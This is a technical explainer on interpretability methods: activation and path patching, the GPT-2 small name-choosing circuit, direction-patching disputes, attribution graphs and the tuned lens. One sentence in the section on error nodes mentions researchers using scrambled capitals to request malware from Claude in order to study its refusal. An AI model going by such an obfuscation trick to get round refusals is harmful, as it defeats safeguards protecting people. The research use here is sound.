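Each term is a logit difference. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is the altered version. If the right answer's logit is 3 higher than the wrong answer's on the clean prompt and 3 lower on the corrupted one, a patch that makes the two logits equal has recovered 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can also appear to recover the behaviour by damaging the model. The model is usually confident in the wrong answer on the corrupted prompt, so disrupting it can bring the two logits closer together. Checking each logit separately helps to detect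 this.

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain it. Both results hold only for the chosen pair of prompts, and an activation can pass one test and fail the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's clean output does not restore the completion, because "Peace" is still missing. But corrupting the head's output on the clean prompt breaks the completion. The head is therefore necessary but not sufficient, which is probably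 common for early components, since later ones combine their outputs with other information. Projecting the head's output directly through the unembedding would not reveal its role either, because the head writes only a copy of "Nobel", which the neuron then uses to promote "Prize".

Restoring the neuron alone is enough because its clean activation already reflects everything the head did, so a successful restoration doesn't show that earlier components are irrelevant. The results reverse when either of two components is enough by itself. Restoring one then brings the answer back, but breaking one doesn't remove it because the other still produces it.

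### Patching one path at a time

A patched activation changes the input to every later layer, so ordinary patching measures a total effect. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure the routes separately. They choose a sender, such as an early head, and one or more receivers, and then:

1. run the model on the original prompt and on a contrasting prompt, saving the activations from both
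2. rerun the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the contrasting prompt and every other head frozen at its original output, and record what the receivers would compute from this
3. rerun the original prompt once more with the recorded values at the receivers, letting everything after them respond normally

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the experiment measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. If the receiver is a later head's query, which helps determine where that head attends, the experiment measures the sender's influence through that head's attention.

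In the earlier three-token example, removing the early component's output from only the direct path would lower the logits of A, B and C by (1, 0.2, 0). Removing it from only the later block's input would raise A's logit by 0.9, leave B's unchanged and lower C's by 2. Ordinary patching would measure only the sum of these effects, a decrease of (0.1, 0.2, 2), while the direct projection gives only the direct effect.

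Wang and colleagues' direct path is slightly broader than the one a projection describes. They freeze attention heads but recompute MLP layers, so an effect that passes through a later MLP layer still counts as direct.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification, and the right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name has a higher logit than every other token.

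The contrasting prompts replace the names with three unrelated ones, so no name is repeated. The table lists the main heads found, in the order the model uses them, with layers numbered from zero.

| Heads | Layers | Where they write | Where they mainly attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal the repetition and where the name first appeared |
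| Induction | 5, 6 | second "John" | "went" | Send a similar signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | last token | second "John" | Turn the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9, 10 | last token | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them, the name-movers, pushed the logits towards the right name, and two others pushed them away from it. Unembedding describes the name-movers well. When Wang and colleagues simulated one of these heads attending fully to a name and projected what it would write, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

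The next step was to patch the paths into the name-movers' queries to find out why they attend to "Mary". This identified four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the sentence's subject, here "John"). When the paths from these heads were patched, the name-movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore make the model more likely to predict "Mary" by changing where later heads attend.

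Wang and colleagues then asked what information these heads send. They patched the heads' outputs from sentences that changed which name was repeated, where it had first appeared, or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31 · P + 0.99 · N

Here P is 1 if the position information is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. N is 1 if the name information is unchanged, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. Reversing only the position information changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. Reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77.

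The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

The early heads matter here mainly because they indicate where a name appeared, and the name itself makes little difference. A list of promoted words can't show that position. These heads also write at the second "John", so their direct effect on the prediction at the end of the sentence is exactly zero.

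A projection could correctly describe what an induction head does in general but mislead about its role in a particular task. Induction heads normally continue repeated text, so projecting their output at the second "John" would probably favour "went", the word after the first "John". In this sentence, however, the same output helps later heads select "Mary" instead of "John".

The choice of corrupted prompt also matters here. Suppose it is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer changes to "John", but the repeated name still comes second in the opening clause, so the position signal is the same. Patching a duplicate-token head between these prompts would have little effect, and one might wrongly conclude that the head is irrelevant.

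### How complete the circuit is

The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that act as backups. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two opposing heads came even closer to the full model's performance, so matching performance is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

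A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still perform similarly. The circuit passed for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap between the two of up to 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. They also gave no detailed account of the MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed.

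One test of the explanation changed only the prompt. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that did this, such as "Mary had a good day", raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence used the already repeated name instead, the rate fell to 0.4%.

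Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, later found that the position information is more widely distributed than the circuit suggests. They searched each layer-8 head for a direction that would reverse the model's choice when patched, and found none in any single head. Patching a direction in that layer's two S-inhibition heads together reversed the choice less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the whole attention layer. This test is harder than Wang and colleagues' because the patch has to reverse the answer, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that those two heads matter most.

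### Causes that patching misses

As the ablation experiments showed, testing heads one at a time can miss backups. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to a problem in the philosophy of causation. On a simple counterfactual account, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock caused it to break.

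If two neurons can each push a later neuron to its maximum, removing only one of them could leave the later neuron unchanged. Mueller recommends testing combinations of components, and activating components as well as removing them, but notes that no one has yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Several causes of the same effect usually add together, so removing any one of them still makes a measurable difference. Backup heads differ because they stay mostly inactive until the main heads fail.

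Mueller's other problem is that effects don't always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early head might cause one later head to add 2 to a logit and another to subtract 2. Each path has an effect, but patching the early head doesn't change the logit. So we can't conclude that an early component affects the output just because it affects something that does.

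Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring each path's effect on the final logit difference. However, requiring such an effect can leave out early components that explain how an important later one works. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a very small model, in which earlier researchers had mapped the features used to continue numbered lists. Because their map included only features that affected the output, a layer 3 feature that tracks succession appeared with no inputs.

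Mueller reran the analysis with that feature's activation as the target instead of the logits, and found layer-0 features for particular numbers, which fed layer-1 features for sequences of numbers and then layer-2 features for increasing sequences. The rerun also found features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the test data more than counting. Measuring effects on intermediate components can therefore recover the role of early features, but it may produce a much longer list of features to interpret.

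### The dispute over patching a single direction

A whole activation contains many kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within it. If v is a direction of length 1, h is the activation on the current prompt and h′ is the activation on the other prompt, the patched activation is

h + (v · h′ − v · h) · v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used this method to look for the position signal in GPT-2 small. One candidate was the direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that most strongly shifts the name-movers' attention between the two names. They patched it between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. This reduced the right name's lead by an average of 111.5%, and the model gave the wrong name 45.1% of the time. Patching all 768 dimensions of the stream at that position reduced the lead by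 123.6%, and the model gave the wrong name 54.8% of the time.

A single direction thus accounted for most of the effect, and Makelov and colleagues found it from the attention heads that read it, without using the unembedding matrix. They also trained a direction to change the answer as much as possible. The trained direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the attention-based one and a larger effect, reducing the lead by 140.7%.

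The same training also found a direction among the layer-8 MLP neurons that reduced the lead by 46.7%, but patching all those neurons together increased the lead by 8%. Makelov and colleagues call the single-direction result an illusion, and explain it with a tiny network that returns its input x. Its three neurons have the values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Neuron 1 therefore varies with x without affecting the output, and neuron 2, which could affect the output, is always 0.

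Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2. The neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as well as copying neuron 3, which normally carries the signal, but it uses the variation in neuron 1 to activate a dormant pathway through neuron 2.

In GPT-2 small, removing the part of the MLP direction that the layer's output weights ignore reduced the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The same kind of removal reduced the effect of the trained residual-stream direction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

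Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that the next weights ignore, so a genuine representation can include some of that variation. They apply the test to neuron 3 in the tiny network and find that the remaining part of its direction moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct neuron. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output reaches 5. The direction that uses the dormant pathway also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network.

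Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patching the MLP direction made the model give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a null result. They point out that a logit difference can halve when the right name's probability falls only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component still matters if patching it consistently removes about half the logit difference. Both groups agree that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the position information.

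*Whose Effect Is It?* gives a way to interpret such results without deciding what counts as an illusion. To first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation sum to the effect of patching all of it. If one direction reduces the lead by 46.7% and the whole MLP activation increases it by 8%, the rest of the activation must increase it by roughly 55%. The network normally produces both effects together, but patching one direction separates them.

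Patching a direction can overstate the input's actual effect, especially if the direction was trained to produce a large effect. In one small model, a direction trained to change the model's classification of film reviews moved the logit difference three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the input's actual effect removed most of the excess. Patching the whole activation is therefore a useful check on any claim about a direction inside it.

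### Comparing lens readings with patches

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared lens readouts of a model's internal states with the effects of patching those same states. They used Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers, and prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin" step by step, the model must first identify Texas. They read each state with the logit lens and with the J-lens, which also includes the average response of later layers.

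The table gives their results for 25 questions about US cities that the model answered correctly. The layers for the lens readings are medians.

| | At the city, e.g. "Dallas" | At the last token, "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens has the US state in its top five | from layer 22 | from layer 25 |
| J-lens has the US state in its top five | from layer 7 | from layer 23 |
| Copying the whole vector from another city's prompt changes the answer | up to layer 24 | from layer 25 |
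| Best success rate when swapping only the US state | 92% | 8% |

For the last row, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the J-lens direction for "Texas" with the one for "California" and checked whether the answer changed to "Sacramento". It usually did when they made the swap at the city token. At the last token, "Texas" was just as readable, but the same swap made the model answer "California". They conclude that the model works out the capital from the information at the city token and doesn't use the readable copy at the last token.

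The failed swap is weaker evidence than the successful one, because the J-lens direction might not match how the model represents the state at the last token. The choice of direction mattered at the city token, where swaps using the words' rows of the unembedding matrix succeeded only 38% of the time and random changes never worked.

Unembedding directions did much better when the aim was to set the next word. On four simpler tasks, adding a word's unembedding row to the last token's vector made that word the top prediction at least 90% of the time from layers 6 to 8 onwards. The J-lens direction became this reliable only between layers 22 and 30. So a vector written early in the model can promote the words in its direct projection, at least when it is large enough and added at the last position. The added vector had the same length as the existing one, which is probably much longer than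 the vector a single feature writes.

Patching also detected information that neither lens could usefully isolate. When the model had to give a word's antonym or its French translation, swapping the input word along either lens's direction succeeded at most 7% of the time. Copying the whole vector from a prompt with the other word succeeded 80% to 88% of the time.

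## Attribution graphs: following an early feature through later ones

Path patching measures one route through the model at a time, and a researcher has to choose which to test. An attribution graph estimates, for one prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, so it can suggest where an early feature's effect goes even when the researcher has no hypothesis. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the current version at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), extending a method that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published in 2024.

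### Building a graph

One feature's contribution to another is well defined only if every step between them is linear, so building an attribution graph involves replacing or freezing the nonlinear steps.

A cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. Like an ordinary transcoder feature, each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer. But it writes a separate vector into the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later layer. The estimate for one MLP therefore adds up contributions from its own layer and all earlier ones:

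estimated output of MLP ℓ = Σ aᵢ · vᵢ,ℓ

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and vᵢ,ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalises active features. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token.

The estimates are imperfect, so Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's true output and its estimate. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values recorded on the prompt. The resulting model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold a feature must pass to become active.

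The graph's nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge = aₛ · wₛₜ

where wₛₜ is how much one unit of s adds to t along every route that passes through no other feature. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, and those into an output token add up to its logit, apart from fixed bias terms.

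Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights into each node so that they sum to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path from the node to the output and add up the results. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

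### The three-token model as a graph

The earlier three-token example makes a small graph. Suppose the later block is an MLP with a single feature, which detects the first coordinate. The early component has an activation of 1, and its direct edges to A, B and C are 1, 0.2 and 0, the same as its direct projection. It also has an edge of 1 to the later feature, which has edges of −0.9 to A and 2 to C. The path through the later feature therefore contributes −0.9 to A and 2 to C. Adding the direct edges gives the total effect, (0.1, 0.2, 2).

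The influence scores are less informative here. All of C's input comes from the later feature, and all of that feature's input comes from the early one, so the early feature's influence on C is 1, the maximum. A receives 1 from the early feature and −0.9 from the later one, which are shares of 53% and 47% in absolute value. Both shares trace back to the early feature, so its influence on A is also 1, even though it raises C's logit by 2 and A's by only 0.1. Influence is useful for deciding which nodes to inspect, but it doesn't show when two paths cancel.

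A cross-layer transcoder could also describe this model with one feature, which writes (1, 0.2, 0) early and (−0.9, 0, 2) at the later layer. The logits would be the same, but the graph would have an edge of 2 directly from the early feature to C.

The training penalty seems to favour such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes, so a feature that writes equally to four layers incurs at most twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer. Four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

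Real graphs contain similar shortcuts. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but in the per-layer graph the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the model really does this.

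### Completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues' main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". They pruned the graph, grouped features with similar roles, and found three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

The features for "Analytics" act mostly through other features. Attention heads carry their output to the end of the prompt, where it activates "say _A", a feature that promotes an A as the second letter. This feature helps activate a group of features labelled "say DA_", and then "say DAG", which raises the logit of "DAG". All these "say" features are in layer 13 or later.

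Three features respond to the word "Digital", each in different forms and contexts. For this prompt, the only relevant fact about the word is that it starts with D. Projecting these features directly would probably produce forms of "digital", which wouldn't reveal that the features supply a letter of the acronym.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set each group's activations to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph implied. Suppressing "say _A" at this strength had little effect on the final logit, but suppressing it five times as strongly lowered the logit. They attribute the weak effect partly to the group having only one feature, while "say D_" has six.

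Intervening on a cross-layer feature is awkward because it writes to many layers. Simply adding its vectors during a run could count the same effect twice, since what it writes at layer 3 may represent the real model's response to what it wrote at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. choose a range of layers
2. take the original MLP outputs in that range and change only the part that comes from the chosen feature
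3. hold those outputs fixed, and let the MLP layers after the range respond normally

Attention patterns stay fixed throughout. Within the range, other features can't respond to the change.

They applied this to each "Analytics" feature, starting at layer 1 and varying the last layer in the range. The effect on the logit of "DAG" levelled off before layer 13, then shrank as the range approached the final layer. Extending the range at first includes more of what the feature writes. Once the range reaches the "say" features, extending it also stops them from responding, which blocks the main route to the output.

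If the range covered every layer, no MLP could respond, and only the feature's direct edge to the logit would remain. The decline is therefore a rough measure of how much of the effect depends on later features. The steering factor in this experiment was large, so the effect sizes may differ on an ordinary run.

### What counts as a direct edge

A direct edge in an attribution graph includes more paths than the direct effect defined earlier. These paths only have to bypass other features, so they can pass through any number of attention heads with frozen patterns. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states this for a feature in layer 0, whose "direct effect" on a logit may pass through the residual stream alone or through attention as well. A feature at an early word can therefore have a direct edge to the final prediction even though its direct effect in the narrower sense is zero.

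For a cross-layer feature, a direct edge also includes the effect of the vectors the feature writes at later layers. A layer-1 feature could have a strong edge to a logit because of a vector it writes at layer 17, even if its layer-1 vector projects onto unrelated words. In the one-feature version of the three-token model, the direct edge to C is 2, but projecting the early vector gives C a score of 0.

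A strong direct edge is not evidence that the direct projection of an early vector is right. The edge and the projection agree only if the routes through attention and the later vectors contribute little, and even then the edge depends on the feature's activation and the normalisation on that prompt.

### Token lists as labels for the nodes

A graph is only as informative as its node labels, which people often write using token lists. Ameisen and colleagues find it easiest to label early features that respond to particular words and late features that promote particular words. For features in the middle layers, they may combine the texts that activate a feature, its token list and its connections. Their interface shows a token list for every feature, but they note that the lists are typically more meaningful in later layers.

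*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, found that projections can mislead even when they include the vectors a feature writes at later layers. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. For each important feature, they added up the vectors it writes at all layers and projected the sum onto two-digit numbers. They repeated this with different starting years to see how the scores changed.

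The feature that contributed most to "18" was in layer 8. Judging by the texts that activated it most, it responds to the largest year in a sequence. Its projection mostly promoted numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire suggests that looking at each feature in isolation misses how features combine. If so, both descriptions could be correct, and the comparison to the starting year could come from several features together.

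Another feature promoted even numbers when the starting year was odd, which doesn't help with this task. In other texts it fired just before the second half of a contrast, such as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. The projection onto numbers alone would have suggested a feature about arithmetic.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested whether connections describe a feature's effect better than its token list does. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, two middle-layer features were active, with similar activating texts and token lists full of "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's strongest connections were to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the hex value of green.

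Anthropic then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify that feature by ranking the candidates. The table gives the average position of the correct feature, where 0 means it always came first and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
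|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and token list | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Token lists barely helped Claude, and downstream features helped somewhat more. But Anthropic chose groups whose token lists looked alike, which biased the comparison against the lists, and ten groups is a small sample. Even with all three kinds of information, Claude was far from reliable.

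Anthropic chose which downstream features to show using the fixed weights between features rather than the graph for one prompt. They adjusted each weight for how strongly the two features are active on the same text, because large weights often connect features that are never active together. The adjusted weights cover only connections through the residual stream, so they exclude anything an attention head carries to another position.

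### Why a head attends where it does

With attention frozen, an attribution graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend.

This gap matters for early features that help later heads find the right position. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes some of their graphs "essentially useless".

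Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap. A head's score for an earlier position depends on the residual streams at both positions. Writing each stream as a sum of features splits the score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ aᵢ · bⱼ · Mᵢⱼ + remainder

Here aᵢ is a feature's activation at the attending position, bⱼ is a feature's activation at the position it may attend to, and Mᵢⱼ is the head's weight for that pair of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, which identifies the heads whose attention scores need explaining.

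In the "Aunt Sally" example, induction happens in the two steps described earlier. In the first, features for first names attend to features for titles, which creates a feature at "Sally" that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. In the second, heads at the next "Aunt" attend to that feature and copy "Sally".

They tested this by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where certain heads used it to decide where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This required changing 3% to 10% of the heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

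To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. As a result, edges through MLP layers are only first-order approximations, which may be specific to the prompt. Explaining a position's attention score also doesn't fully explain why a head attends to it, because attention depends on the scores of all positions, and one may get most of the attention mainly because the others scored low. In April 2026, Neuronpedia, which hosts the public version of the graph interface, announced circuit tracing with attention.

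### Errors and inactive features

Error nodes can hide an early feature's effect. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. If an early feature affects the output through something the transcoder failed to capture, the graph omits that part of its effect. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", about 61% of the influence on the answer "telephone" traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, only 37% traced back to the prompt.

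The problem can be much worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capitals to ask Claude for malware, and Claude refused. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Graphs also leave out inactive features. They don't show a backup feature that would activate if an early feature were missing, so they can't be used to predict this kind of self-repair. They also don't show features that an early feature keeps inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", on which the "can't answer" features are active.

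The transcoder may also compute things differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with all its MLP layers replaced by the transcoder, without error nodes or frozen attention. Its top next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easier text would probably give a higher figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its own prompts for a much smaller model (0.6 billion parameters).

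The 50% figure doesn't mean that half of all graphs are wrong. Each graph includes error nodes, which make its output match the model's exactly. But they would hide a transcoder that works differently from the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests checking for this by giving each replaced layer either the original model's inputs or inputs that contain the errors of earlier replacements. A perfectly faithful replacement would do about equally well in both cases.

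Newer transcoders may leave less of the model's computation unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets the number of features used at each layer through training, and reports graphs that depend less on error nodes.

### Using a graph as a hypothesis

An attribution graph proposes a sequence of steps that a model takes on one prompt. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare such graphs to execution traces, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the proposed steps.

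Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, open software for making and testing these graphs, with transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They reproduced an earlier result on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Gemma-2 2B, the graph contained "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". At the "Dallas" position, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and added "California" features at ten times their normal strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

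This supports the intermediate step and agrees with Zahedi and colleagues' finding that swapping the state at the city's position changes the capital. But such strong interventions show what the features can do more clearly than how much they normally contribute. Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma's graph also contains shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip "Texas".

Interventions confirm some parts of a graph almost automatically. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, suppressing A while attention is frozen nearly always reduces B's input, because the edge and the experiment use the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the effects after B are the real test. Their tests were also lenient because they usually changed several features at once and tried different layer ranges before choosing the one with the largest effect.

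### Systematic tests

Ameisen and colleagues also removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence, which includes paths through other features, predicted this change best, followed by direct edges to the output and then the features' activations. A direct edge therefore leaves out useful information about a feature's effect, even though it includes attention and the feature's writes to later layers.

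In a test on the same number of prompts, influence predicted how much removing one feature would change another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Features with high influence and no measured effect, or the reverse, were fairly rare.

The researchers made the same small change in the real model and in the graph's version of it, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer on, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity would have that same error, so the graph's version seems to have got the size of the effect roughly right and its direction somewhat wrong. Over more layers, the direction gradually got worse and the size could become very wrong. The researchers suspect that the errors in size arise partly because the graph's version leaves out changes in normalisation.

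These errors should affect early features most, so an attribution graph is probably better at showing which features an early feature acts on next than at showing how much it eventually changes a logit. Attention patterns were also frozen in both models, so the comparison excluded any effects of changing where heads attend.

Few outside researchers have tested attribution graphs so far. A 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, found no separate audit of their faithfulness, or that of cross-layer transcoders, comparable to the audits of sparse autoencoders. Two other 2026 papers have tested related graphs built from sparse autoencoder features.

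*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) checked the strongest edges in graphs of 300 conversations, using 36,000 interventions. It added a source feature's vector throughout one turn and measured the change in the target feature's input. The edge's sign matched the sign of this change nearly every time, and at least 95% of the time in each graph. But the input was measured before the target's threshold was applied, so the test doesn't show whether the target switches on or off.

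*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that this last step causes most of the trouble. Li mainly studied autoencoders that score every feature, keep a fixed number with the highest scores, and set the rest to zero. In Pythia-70M, for example, they keep 16 of 32,768. Across five pairs of autoencoders, removing one feature changed which features were kept in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the set of active features fixed, so it misses every such change.

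For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the graph's median error in predicting the next layer's activations was 0.739, where 0 would be exact and predicting no change would give 1. Li then used the graph's weights to update every feature's score, including the inactive ones, and chose the top 16 again, which reduced the error to 0.121. The linear weights were fairly accurate, and most of the original error came from keeping the same features active.

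Yet the corrected graph predicted the intervention's effect on the model's output less accurately than the original graph did. Li tested this by putting both sets of predicted activations back into the model and measuring how much the output favored the verb form that agreed with the subject. The features that had switched on or off represented a larger change than the one the model made.

Features switching on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the change in activations with the public autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features, but only 5% with a pair of autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score. Some of the switching therefore seems to come from the autoencoder rather than the model. So a graph can be wrong about which features respond to an early one and still be roughly right about the output, or the reverse.

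Li tested only the step from one layer to the next, so the results don't show how these errors build up over the many layers after an early feature. The cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* use a third rule, which keeps every feature whose score passes that feature's own threshold. Under this rule, a feature's activation also jumps when it switches on, but Li didn't test any autoencoders that use it.

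## Projections that account for later layers

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but people who label features usually want one token list that applies to every prompt. The direct projection gives them one by treating the layers it skips as if they did nothing. Several methods keep the single list but put a matrix, M, in place of those layers:

U · M · v

If M is the identity matrix, this is the direct projection. The choice of M determines what the list describes, and an M that predicts the model's output well can still mislead about what a direction does.

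### The tuned lens

One way to get M is to train it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, did this for each layer of several open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Their lens reads a state h as

U · norm(A · h + b)

The logit lens leaves out the output of the remaining layers, although the average of that output may be far from zero. The tuned lens corrects for this average with a learned vector b, and uses a learned matrix A to allow for layers that store the same information along different directions. Training adjusts A and b, without changing the model, until the tuned lens's word probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible.

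Belrose and colleagues call the change in directions between layers representational drift. To look for it in Pythia-12B, they calculated a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how the coordinates of the layer's states vary together. Two coordinates with extreme values, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison at first. After they removed these, the matrices grew steadily less alike as the distance between layers increased. A lens trained on one layer worked fairly well on nearby layers, but it did worse where the covariances differed more (rank correlation −0.78).

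Covariances can also change because later layers add new information, so the change doesn't prove that any particular direction has moved. But it fits Oskin's finding that early vectors keep little of their direction.

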